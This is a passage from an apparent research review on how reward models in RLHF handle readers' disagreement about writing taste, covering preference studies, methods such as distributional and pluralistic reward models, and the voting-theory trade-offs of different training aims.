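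For the abstracts, Sourati and colleagues assumed the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line without ChatGPT. If the decline was already speeding up, they would wrongly attribute the extra decline to ChatGPT. Repeating the analysis with false release dates, such as November 2020, would expose this problem. A comparison group of writers with little access to AI would help more, because it would show how writing changed over the same months without the tool.

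Even if AI use explained all of the change, these studies wouldn't show that preference training was responsible. Sourati and colleagues suggest that both pretraining and annotators' preferences narrow what models write, but they tested only finished models. They could separate the stages of post-training by repeating their rewriting experiment with two saved copies of a model such as OLMo 3, one with supervised fine-tuning alone and one with preference training as well. If both copies rewrote the same 1,000 stories and the second made them more alike than the first did, preference training would be the likely cause.

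## How much do readers disagree about writing, and do reward models register it?

How much readers disagree depends heavily on which texts they compare. In one study, three professional readers all chose the same story in 71% of comparisons. In another, 25 people judged each item in a deliberately varied set of chatbot answers and often disagreed. Reward models can learn which stories a given group of readers will favour, but there is little evidence that their scores reflect when readers are divided.

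### Twenty-five opinions on one answer

Most preference datasets record only a few opinions per item, too few to tell a 60/40 split from a 90/10 one. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 for each item, using 50 real requests from Infinity-Chat, the dataset behind their *Artificial Hivemind* study. For each request, they sorted many models' answers into 15 clusters and picked one from each, so that the answers would differ. On the crowd-work site Prolific, 2,296 people rated the answers from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs per request, marking one answer as much better or slightly better than the other, or the two as similar. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

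These requests came from ordinary chatbot use, so the ratings cover more than literary taste. For example, one pair was two Google ads for a mobile car-detailing business.

Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement mainly by entropy, which is 0 when everyone picks the same option and 2.32 bits when votes spread evenly over five options. Most pairs were towards the high end. But entropy also counts differences in how strongly people prefer an answer. If 13 people call an answer much better and 12 call it slightly better, the entropy is about 1 bit, even though all 25 prefer it.

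For pairs, Jiang and colleagues also used a measure that counts only the direction of the vote:

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the "similar" votes) / all votes

The result is 0.5 whether 12 people prefer one answer, 12 prefer the other and one calls them similar, or all 25 call them similar. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish indifference from opposed tastes, although only opposed tastes leave some readers disappointed when a model always writes the same answer.

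### Do reward models do worse on contested answers?

Jiang and colleagues compared the average human rating of each answer with scores from six reward models and from two model judges, each given two sets of instructions. They also measured how probable each answer was under 56 language models. To compare the rankings, they used rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

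On average, reward models' scores had a correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings, and judges' scores had a correlation of 0.31. Plain probability, which measures how predictable the text is, did slightly better at 0.36, even though reward models are trained to predict preferences. Typicality bias would produce this result, although clear writing also tends to be more probable. Individual reward models ranged from 0.08 for one of Nvidia's to 0.46 for one from the Tülu family.

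Jiang and colleagues conclude that models match human judgement less well on answers of similar quality and on contested answers. In the strictest version of their main test, they set aside answers with unusually high or low ratings, which left 598 of the 750, and the reward models' average correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.21. On the 30 most contested answers, those with the highest entropy, the average was −0.07.

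But correlation would fall on these subsets even if a scorer were just as good there as elsewhere. When answers differ little in quality, the same small errors in scoring are more likely to put them in the wrong order. If a selection shrinks the spread of the ratings to a fraction u of its original size, a correlation of r becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the ratings follow a bell curve, cutting off the extremes in this way leaves about 69% of the spread. The formula then predicts a fall from 0.33 to 0.23, close to the observed 0.21. For the Tülu reward model it predicts 0.34, against an observed 0.35. The formula is only approximate here because it applies to ordinary correlation, but it accounts for nearly all of the fall without assuming that the reward models are especially weak on similar answers.

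Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3, so the averages for the most contested answers bunch together in the middle of the scale. These averages are also less certain. With 25 ratings, the standard error is about 0.28 points when the ratings are evenly spread, compared with 0.14 when most raters agree to within a point.

These two effects can be large. Suppose a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point on every answer. If the true averages across all answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 and are measured with a standard error of 0.2, the scorer's correlation with the measured averages would be 0.49. If the contested answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.28, the correlation among them would be only 0.21, even though the scorer is just as accurate on those answers.

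Jiang and colleagues repeated their analysis with other ways of choosing the subsets and say the findings are consistent. For answers of similar quality, however, the reward models' correlation stayed between 0.28 and 0.33 when they picked the 40% of answers closest in rating within each request, but fell to between 0.10 and 0.16 when they picked the closest 40% across all requests.

A smaller spread would produce this contrast. Some requests get better answers than others, and choosing within each request preserves those differences. They can keep the correlation high if it is calculated across all requests together, as the full-set figure is. Choosing from the whole pool removes these differences. The alternative subsets therefore show that the result doesn't come from one filter, but they don't answer the objection.

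The alternative measures of disagreement give less consistent results. One of the six is the share of raters who didn't choose the most common rating. On the 30 answers that were most contested by that measure, the reward models' correlation was 0.38, higher than on the full set. But with so few answers, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.35 in either direction, so neither this result nor the −0.07 is strong evidence. A fairer test would measure how well the average rating from half the raters predicts the average from the other half on the same answers, and use that as the standard for the reward models.

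Correlation also can't test Jiang and colleagues' main worry, that reward models give clearly different scores to answers people find equally good. Suppose one reward model gives such answers 2.01 and 2.00, and another gives them 5 and 1, both in random order. Both models would have a near-zero correlation with human ratings, even though the first scores the answers almost equally, as people do. RLHF would barely distinguish between the answers with the first model but would strongly favour one of them with the second.

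### How often professional readers agree

Researchers who train models for creative writing still relied on small panels in 2026 to check their results. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write better stories by having a frozen copy of it compare drafts. Three professionals with creative-writing experience then compared 500 pairs of stories, one written before training and one after, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time.

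All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and any two of them agreed on between 76.8% and 84.8%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since all three usually chose the trained model. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Motwani and colleagues report a score of 0.548, which they call moderate and consistent with earlier work on creative writing.

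These figures are consistent with very different patterns of disagreement. Every pair might have one story that 89% of readers prefer, in which case three readers would be unanimous about 71% of the time. Or all readers might agree on 61% of the pairs and be evenly split on the rest. Three readers would still agree by chance on a quarter of the evenly split pairs, so the total would again be about 71%. A developer could ignore the disagreement more safely in the first case than in the second, but three votes per pair aren't enough to distinguish them.

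The comparison was also between versions of a model before and after training meant to improve it. Readers would probably have disagreed more about two good stories in different styles.

### What accuracy means when the label is a vote

Researchers usually test reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives a higher score to the text labelled as better. If the label comes from readers' votes, even a perfect model can't reach 100%. The table shows the highest expected accuracy, which a scorer reaches by always picking the text most readers prefer. The last column shows how often another reader from the same population would match a label chosen by three others.

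| Readers who prefer the more popular text | Best accuracy, one vote per label | Best accuracy, majority of three | Another reader, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 53% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 61% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 88% |

In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested seven reward models on data labelled by single votes. They collected 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and kept only subjective requests. About 18% of these were about creative writing and literature. The models' average accuracy ranged from 60% to 69%, while the best of them scored 84% on a general benchmark.

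The lower scores could mean that the reward models judge subjective answers poorly, or that readers disagree about them. If the typical pair splits readers 70/30, a score of 69% is close to the best possible. Jia and colleagues have some evidence that many pairs were close. Two other people reviewed 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of them. But one acceptable answer can still be clearly worse than another, and single votes don't show how divided other users would be.

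Jia and colleagues also argue that users apply conflicting criteria. They had GPT-4o suggest reasons for preferring each answer, then found that the reasons for winning answers did not differ as a group from those for losing answers. Some reasons favoured detail, for example, and others favoured brevity. This is weak evidence of conflict between users, because GPT-4o had to produce reasons for both sides of every pair and the voters gave none themselves. The same user might also want detail in a travel guide and brevity in a toast.

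Accuracy is also limited as a measure of taste because it depends only on which text scores higher. If 70% of readers prefer one text, a reward model gets the same credit whether its score gap implies a 70% or a 99% preference for that text. A model could therefore have the highest possible accuracy without reflecting any disagreement among readers.

### Removing errors from the comparison

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to test taste separately from error detection. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres from poetry and fiction to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automated filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the request.

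Annotators with eight hours of training then scored each text from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and publishable, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the pair passed a check for problems such as a large difference in length.

The table shows accuracy by type of scorer. The reasoning reward models write out an analysis before choosing.

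| Scorer | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 47–63% | 51–56% |
| Fourteen model judges | 46–69% | 42–63% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reasoning) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Standard reward models averaged 52.7% and general-purpose judges 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The three reasoning reward models averaged about 65% across both languages, though the weakest scored at chance in Chinese. Ying and colleagues cite 81.8% for reasoning reward models, which is one model's score in one language, and suggest that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning. But reasoning didn't help the general-purpose judges. OpenAI's o3 scored 48% in English, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't use reasoning, scored 69%.

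Disagreement among annotators can't explain the standard reward models' poor results in English, because the labels followed a strong pattern that these models mostly failed to capture. If every pair were equally contested, an accuracy of 81.8% would be possible only if about 73% or more of the population the annotators were drawn from preferred the chosen text.

It is less clear that the pattern reflected only taste. The chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so the length check left a substantial difference, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. Under the scoring guide, a text that scores 1 may also have awkward word choices or a rigid template, which many readers would call faults. The benchmark requires a score gap and some agreement, so it leaves out many of the pairs that would most divide good readers. It mainly tests whether a scorer's judgments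 match the trained annotators' idea of creative writing.

Some of the numbers are also doubtful. Two standard reward models, one designed for mathematics, have identical English accuracies in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The largest swings between genres, such as accuracies of 18% and 82% on Chinese poetry, seem to come from only 11 poems, since nearly all the accuracies in that column are multiples of one-eleventh.

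### Learning one community's taste

A standard reward model can do much better after training on similar judgements. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of stories from Reddit's forum for writing prompts. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counted as better. Every story had at least ten upvotes, and the winner needed a clear lead. The winner also had to be the later story, so that extra time online couldn't decide the result. Fein and colleagues then balanced the pairs by length, because the winner had originally been the longer story in 65% of them.

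The best standard reward model reached 78% accuracy, and the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Smaller open models scored between 56% and 60%. A reward model that chose directly between the two stories did about as well as the standard type, but adding written reasoning lowered its accuracy to 72%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that judging creative writing requires explicit reasoning. A more likely explanation for the contrast with WritingPreferenceBench is that the reward models there had not been trained on judgements like the ones they had to predict. Training a standard reward model on the WritingPreferenceBench annotators' scores would test this.

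These preferences reflect the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour, while many losers were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors didn't usually distinguish winners from losers. A reader who prefers quiet, serious fiction might disagree with a reward model that had learned this taste perfectly.

Readers also upvote each story separately, so the same person can upvote both, and people who dislike a story may leave no trace. When the counts are small, much of the difference between them is luck. If 24 upvotes fell at random on two equally popular stories, a gap at least as wide as 14 to 10 would occur more than half the time. So some of the missing 22% is probably impossible to predict.

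Fein and colleagues tested whether their results held for machine writing by generating 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and having their reward model pick the best and worst. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers judged each pair, and their preferences generally matched the model's. However, the best and worst of 64 stories are easy to tell apart, so this result is little evidence of whether the model would match readers on stories with nearly equal scores.

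### Expert and general readers

Which text readers prefer can depend on who the readers are. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, almost all from leading graduate (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and three language models each wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers and 131 general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

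When the models were given a prompt, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, 62% of the experts' votes went to the AI passages. General readers preferred AI writing in both conditions.

The groups also gave different reasons. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and ease of reading, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. According to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), passages that scored higher on an AI detector were less popular, but mainly with MFA-trained readers. Crowd workers may therefore reward, or at least tolerate, the habits that make models' writing alike, and a reward model trained on their votes would learn to do the same.

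Fine-tuning on books narrowed, but did not close, the gap between the two groups of readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* estimates that a fine-tuned model's passage would win on writing quality 58% of the time with MFA-trained readers and 70% with college-educated general readers. For faithfulness to the author's style, the estimates were 74% and 80%.

Hume would probably have trusted the experts, who have the practice and breadth of comparison he asked for. But these experts had learned to write in similar programmes, and the same 28 people wrote the human passages. Their preference for those passages could reflect better judgement, a shared style, or both. Testing experts from another tradition, such as romance editors or critics outside the United States, would help separate these explanations.

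### Taste, expertise or carelessness?

Expertise is the easiest of the three to see in these data. Replacing general readers with MFA-trained ones changed the fine-tuned models' estimated win rate on quality by 12 points and reversed the result for prompted models. The 12-point change doesn't measure the share of disagreement due to expertise, because two groups could have identical win rates and still favour different passages, and readers within each group also disagreed.

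Carelessness could explain all of the remaining disagreement or none of it. If Motwani and colleagues' three readers had identical tastes, each would need to pick the wrong story only 11% of the time to produce the observed level of agreement. Readers who never made mistakes would produce the same level if their tastes were evenly divided on 39% of the pairs. Crowd workers might make mistakes more often, especially since Jiang and colleagues told them to follow their intuition when unsure.

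There is therefore no separate estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from stable personal taste. The 25 opinions on each Infinity-Chat answer come from different people, so they show how much opinions vary but not whether each person would hold the same opinion a week later.

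## How could a reward model represent disagreement about taste?

Suppose 100 readers rank three styles of story. Forty-five put plain first, bland second and ornate last. Another 45 put ornate first, bland second and plain last. The other ten put bland first and split evenly on which style comes second. Bland beats plain by 55 votes to 45 and beats ornate by the same margin, although 90 readers prefer another style.

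A standard reward model trained on these votes scores the bland style 0.20 higher than the other two, which tie. If the reference model writes all three equally often and β is 0.1, the best solution is to write in the bland style 79% of the time. That style is the favourite of one reader in ten, whereas the earlier examples of majority amplification ended with the majority's favourite.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training on pooled votes works this way in general. If judges compare all pairs equally often and the reward model is flexible enough, it ranks texts by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each text by the average share of votes it would win against each of the others. The bland text averages 55%, and the plain and ornate texts average 47.5% each.

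Bland could still be the best single choice if people don't mind getting their second favourite. If a reader's favourite style is worth 1, the middle one 0.8 and the least favourite 0, writing only bland gives readers an average of 0.82, and writing only plain gives them 0.49. If the middle style is worth 0.3 instead, bland gives 0.37 and plain gives 0.47. The two averages are equal when the middle style is worth 0.41, but votes don't record how much readers like each style. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average liking from pairwise votes, however many votes it has.

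Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. A few need the grant badly, but each preference counts the same, however strong it is, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

### A range of scores for each text

The smallest change to a reward model is to give each text a spread of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each text and predicts votes with

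P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the ratio into a probability. If A's mean is one point higher, A should win 92% of votes when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

This method works with ordinary anonymous votes. The researchers tested it on a dataset in which half the votes were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, with no labels to distinguish them. Differences between the texts' mean scores accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness votes alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture shows that the model had detected the conflicting standards behind the votes.

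For taste, the method has two weaknesses. The spread covers anything that makes votes vary, including carelessness, so a wide spread may only mean that judges were tired. The formula also treats the scores of the two texts as independent. It can give the plain and ornate texts wide spreads and the bland text a narrow one, but it can't represent that the people who love the plain text are the ones who dislike the ornate one.

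A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent readers' opinions of the ornate style, which have two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit with a small network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score for the text. Running it 32 times on the same text gives 32 scores, which can cluster around any number of values.

They compared these clusters with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. When people's helpfulness ratings of an answer included both low and high scores, 63.2% of the model's outputs had several separate clusters, compared with 37.6% when the ratings were at most a point apart. The model was right to produce several clusters more often when people disagreed, but 37.6% is too high for several clusters to be a reliable sign of disagreement.

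Raters can also disagree because some of them make mistakes. They differed by at least two points about the helpfulness of 43% of the answers and about the correctness of 42%. Disagreement about correctness is presumably mostly error, but the model's outputs matched it as closely as they matched disagreement about helpfulness. A model like this could reproduce the spread of opinion about a story without separating taste from mistakes.

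When each text has several ratings, a model can learn their distribution directly. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tried this on judgements of offensive language and hate speech. Models trained on the full distribution learned which items divided people, while models trained to predict only the variance could fit noise. On one dataset, however, predicting the variance worked slightly better for detecting whether raters differed at all.

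### A few groups of readers

Another option is to keep a separate reward model for each of a few groups of raters. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from the raters' votes. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their votes, retrains each model on the votes of its assigned raters, and repeats the last two steps.

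In their main test, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters split between two sets of preferences. After four rounds, the method had sorted every rater correctly. The researchers also trained a single reward model for both groups on similar data, varying the group sizes. When the groups were equal, it predicted the second group's votes with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

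The method requires a record of which votes came from the same person, and someone has to choose the number of groups. The simulated raters fell into two groups because the researchers had designed them that way, but real readers may not divide so neatly. Someone who likes ornate ghost stories and plain comedies would be in the wrong group half the time.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) lets people belong partly to several groups. It gives every text a position in an abstract space and every reader an ideal point, and predicts that a reader will prefer whichever of two texts is nearer to that point. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all readers share. Suppose one prototype is at 0 (plain) and another is at 10 (ornate). A reader with a weight of 70% on the first and 30% on the second has an ideal point of 3, so the model predicts that they will prefer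 a story at 4 to one at 1.

The 100 readers fit this picture well, with bland at 5 and the ten readers who like it best near it. A second version of the method lets the prototypes change with the prompt, which could represent the reader who loves ornate ghost stories. But the basic version can't represent a reader whose taste is more extreme than every prototype, because an average of the prototypes always lies between them.

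The method needs some votes from a new reader to estimate the weights. Chen and colleagues add that datasets collected under strict rubrics reveal little about how raters differ, because the instructions tell them all to apply the same standards.

### One reader at a time

The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a family of models that treat disagreement as systematic variation between annotators. These models represent each annotator and each item as a list of numbers. A reward model built this way can give the same story a different score for each reader.

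Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a simple formula for reader h's score for text y:

r_h(y) = w_h1 × φ_1(y) + w_h2 × φ_2(y) + …

The features φ are properties of the text learned from everyone's votes, and the weights w_h describe how much reader h likes or dislikes each one. To add a new reader, the method keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes about 30 comparisons that the reader doesn't have to explain.

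Barreto and colleagues tested this on artificial raters, who each liked or disliked 13 properties such as length and the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons, the method predicted new raters' choices about 70% of the time. Given the same ten choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance. That isn't strong evidence against showing a chatbot what someone likes, because both models are old and real readers' tastes are less arbitrary than these raters' were.

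In a second test, other reward models simulated the users, and the method matched or beat a generic reward model in most cases. The simulated users reflect the average opinions of groups of people, and neither test involved individual human readers.

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed, also adapts to each person. It uses a person's past choices to infer a hidden profile and how uncertain that profile is, then scores texts accordingly. Barreto and colleagues found that it was about as accurate as reward features for raters who had already contributed training data (61.5% versus 61.6%).

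A personal model needs enough data from each person and data from many people. Barreto and colleagues show mathematically that collecting more votes from the same raters can't remove all the error, because those raters may not represent everyone else. For example, if nobody in the training data cared about rhythm, the shared features might not include it, and then no choice of weights would capture the taste of a new reader who did.

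*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also builds its personal reward models from shared components, but treats them as potential members of a jury. A system could then use many modelled tastes to judge one answer, without adapting to a single user.

### Criteria in words

Readers who know what they want could state it. Jia and colleagues found that reward models struggled to predict single votes on subjective requests. They also trained reward models that take written criteria as an extra input. Such a model should favour the shorter of two toasts when the stated preference is for concise answers, and the longer one when it is for detail.

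Their model picked the answer that matched the criteria 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4.1. When they used it to rank chatbots, asking for long answers and asking for short ones produced nearly opposite rankings, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

The 97.3% doesn't mean that the model could predict what readers like, because GPT-4o wrote the criteria after seeing both answers. It wrote them as reasons someone might prefer one or the other, so they often hinted strongly at the preferred answer. Actual readers would write their criteria in advance, and might leave out what matters most to them or ask for "original" stories but still prefer familiar ones.

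Jia and colleagues gave all the criteria equal importance, but other methods let users set weights. *MPO* (2025) describes multi-objective RLHF as combining separate rewards with weights that add up to 1. For example, a reader might put 0.7 on voice and 0.3 on plot. This approach is easy to inspect and adjust, but it needs a good reward model for each criterion. "Voice" is itself a matter of taste, so readers who agree on the weights may still disagree about the scores.

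### A panel that splits as readers do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small weighted panel of reward models. The panel is calibrated if, for each pair of texts, the weighted share of members that score one text higher matches the share of readers who prefer it. For the three styles, a panel could have one member for each of the four rankings, weighted 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%.

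The method needs several votes on each pair but not the voters' identities. It trains the first member of the panel on the vote shares, trains the next on the first one's errors, adjusts the weights, and continues. On four datasets, panels of two to four members predicted vote shares better than any single scorer that picks a winner. Gains tapered off at about six members.

A scorer that only picks a winner is an easy baseline to beat, because it is wrong by 30 percentage points on a pair where preferences split 70–30. An ordinary reward model can use the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the 70%. The panel's advantage is that each member has its own consistent taste, so a developer can train a separate language model for each.

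Even a perfectly calibrated panel may have the wrong members. A second group of 100 readers might include 55 who put bland first and 45 who put it last. If the 55 and the 45 each split about evenly between plain and ornate, bland again wins 55–45 against both, and plain and ornate tie. The vote shares are the same as in the first group, but bland is now the favourite of 55 readers instead of ten. A panel trained on the votes could match either population, or one in between. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest asking people to rank several answers or pick the best of them. Asking each reader for one favourite would distinguish these two populations.

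The table summarizes the options.

| Method | What it stores | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | A spread of scores for each text | Anonymous votes, or several ratings per text | Mixes taste with error and doesn't show who likes what |
| Latent groups | A reward model or prototype for each group | Several votes from each identified rater | Real readers may not fit the groups |
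| Personal scores | Shared features and each reader's weights | Many raters, plus about 30 votes from a new reader | Can miss tastes absent from the training data |
| Written criteria | A score that depends on stated wishes | Criteria matched with preferred texts | Readers may not know or say what they like |
| Calibrated panel | Several weighted reward models | Several votes per pair | Different populations can produce the same votes |

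### Why storing disagreement is not enough

A reward model can store all this information and still produce the same narrow language model, because RLHF maximizes the average reward. Suppose every reader gives one story a 2, while half give another story a 0 and half give it a 4. Both stories average 2, so training treats them identically. A developer who averages a panel's scores or a set of personal scores loses the disagreement in the same way.

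Wang and colleagues average their 32 scores for their main tests. A language model trained with their reward model did slightly better on two general chatbot benchmarks than models trained with ordinary reward models. This improvement, if real, isn't evidence that the language model writes for more than one taste.

Some methods use the spread of scores, but only to avoid whatever people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores. With one version of their method, this reduced how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, from 32% to 13% on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean score, which slightly improved their model's choices among candidate answers.

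This kind of caution makes sense for safety but can be counterproductive for taste. Suppose again that a reader's middle style is worth 0.3. Plain has a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.49, because readers tend to love it or dislike it, while bland has a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Plain has the higher mean, but after subtracting 0.4 standard deviations, bland leads by 0.29 to 0.27, because the penalty favors a style that leaves nobody very unhappy.

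*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a method for training on rubrics scored by several model judges. The method averages their scores, giving confident judges more weight, and can drop cases on which they disagree. Dropping these cases may remove unreliable rewards when a task has right and wrong answers, but for stories it could remove the cases in which taste matters.

### What should the language model aim for?

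Developers also have to decide what the language model should do about the disagreement. Using the example of the 100 readers, the table compares the usual aim, the highest single score, with four alternatives. The last row assumes that the middle style is worth 0.3.

| Aim | What the model writes | Readers who get their favourite style |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single score | Bland every time | 10% |
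| Match the population | 45% plain, 45% ornate, 10% bland | 41.5% on average |
| Offer the range | One story in each style | 100%, if they look at all three |
| Follow the individual | Each reader's favourite | 100%, if the model knows it |
| Protect the worst-served group | A third in each style | 33% on average |

**Matching the population** preserves variety across readers. A system with a calibrated panel can pick members at random in proportion to their weights and answer with the language model trained on the chosen member's taste. Halpern and colleagues recommend this for creative work such as stories. However, most readers in the example still get a style they didn't want. Barreto and colleagues object that when readers split 51–49, always giving the majority's choice disappoints 49% every time, while sampling in proportion disappoints everyone about half the time.

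Dierking and colleagues show how to build a target mix into training itself. The developer states how often each perspective should appear, and training maximizes the usual RLHF objective while keeping the output close to that mix. If π_RLHF is the ordinary best solution, the new one is

π*(y) = π_RLHF(y) × p*(s) / p_RLHF(s)

where s is the perspective that text y expresses, p_RLHF(s) is how often ordinary RLHF would produce that perspective, and p*(s) is how often the new model does. At β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF would write plain stories 10.6% of the time. To reach a target of 45%, the method makes every plain story about 4.2 times as likely, and it makes every bland story about an eighth as likely.

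One limitation is that the formula leaves the proportions within each style unchanged, so if ordinary RLHF set nearly all its plain stories in a lighthouse, the new model would too. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which differences matter. So far, Dierking and colleagues have run only a preliminary test, on cultural values, in which the method moved a model's answers closer to the target mix.

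A model can also approach the population's mix by imitation, without a reward. In experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, fine-tuning on many people's survey answers brought models close to human variety. But imitation reproduces what people write, which may differ from what they like to read.

**Offering the range** means showing several answers and letting the reader choose. It requires no knowledge of the reader and suits brainstorming, where people expect a list. Three full stories are a lot to read, but three opening paragraphs would often be enough. Halpern and colleagues also mention merging the answers into one consensus answer, which may help with advice or policy. For stories, merging a plain version with an ornate one could easily produce something bland.

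**Following the individual** does best in the example. Barreto and colleagues prove that choosing after learning who the reader is never does worse on average than choosing before. The proof assumes that the model knows the reader's taste. In practice, the model would have to predict that taste and be able to write in the style the reader prefers. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training can damage that ability to write in a given style.

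Chakraborty and colleagues aim to **protect the worst-served group**. At each step, their method finds the group with the lowest reward and trains the language model to do better for it. They compared it with standard RLHF on data in which one simulated group outnumbered the other ten to one. GPT-4 judged whether each trained model's answers beat the starting model's. For the smaller group, the win rate was 60% with their method and 45% with standard RLHF. The larger group did no worse with their method, at 57.5% compared with 55%. The test had only 50 prompts, and two simulated groups may be easier to satisfy together than real ones.

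This aim ignores the size of the groups. In the example, the ten readers who like bland best get as much of the output as each group of 45. A very small group, or one that exists only because some raters voted carelessly, could change what everyone reads. The result also depends on how much people like their second choice. If the bland style scores above 0.5 as a second choice, the best way to meet this aim is to write bland every time.

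### Objections

Personalization could narrow what each person reads. A model that learns that someone likes plain stories may never show them an ornate one, so they will have no chance to change their mind. Hume's reader, who loved Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, had to come across Tacitus first. Halpern and colleagues give this risk as one reason to prefer a small panel to a model for every individual. A less drastic remedy is to reserve some answers, perhaps one in ten, for styles the reader hasn't chosen. But if everyone now gets the same lighthouse story, personal models could make the stories people read more varied overall, even while each reader sees a narrow selection.

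A reward model that represents taste by group can stereotype readers, for example by choosing stories for them according to age or ethnicity. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute much of the diversity in preferences to social and cultural background, but Halpern and colleagues argue that demographic traits explain only part of the variation, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They also cite evidence that language models told to adopt a particular group's viewpoint often produce stereotyped answers. Finding groups from votes avoids assuming that background determines taste, but the model can still treat a reader as a typical member of whichever group the method finds. This is a reason to prefer mixtures or personal weights.

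Some readers' taste may be better informed than others'. If the ten readers who chose the bland story were the only ones who had read widely and had read every story twice, Hume would have given their verdict far more than 10% of the weight. He might also have suspected that the other 90 were responding to surface polish. Developers could give such readers more weight in any of these methods, but they would first have to decide who counts as a good critic. Expert readers seem most useful for removing stories with real faults. When experts disagree about the remaining stories, or when a general reader enjoys the ornate one more, the experts' knowledge doesn't determine which story a reader should be given.

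The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can always satisfy three modest fairness conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, the group should too; the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person should dictate the result.

The Borda count breaks the condition about ranking A and B. If we add a fourth style, sparse, that every reader ranks just below plain, then plain beats sparse 100–0. Plain's average rises from 47.5% to 65%, while bland's stays at 55%. Plain overtakes bland, although no reader has changed their mind about either. Similarly, a batch of slightly worse plain stories in the training data could determine which style a reward model favours.

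The Borda count also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 90 readers with other favourites all pretended to like bland least, its average would drop from 55% to 10%, and plain and ornate would tie at 70%. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but users who know their votes will shape a chatbot might have more.

These results are less of a problem for stories than for elections, because readers don't all have to get the same story. A system that writes differently for each reader doesn't need a collective ranking of plain and ornate prose. It does need a default for new readers, and choosing one default for everybody raises the voting problem again. The system could often avoid this by showing a new reader two short openings and asking which to continue.

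## How could anyone check that a reward model represents taste?

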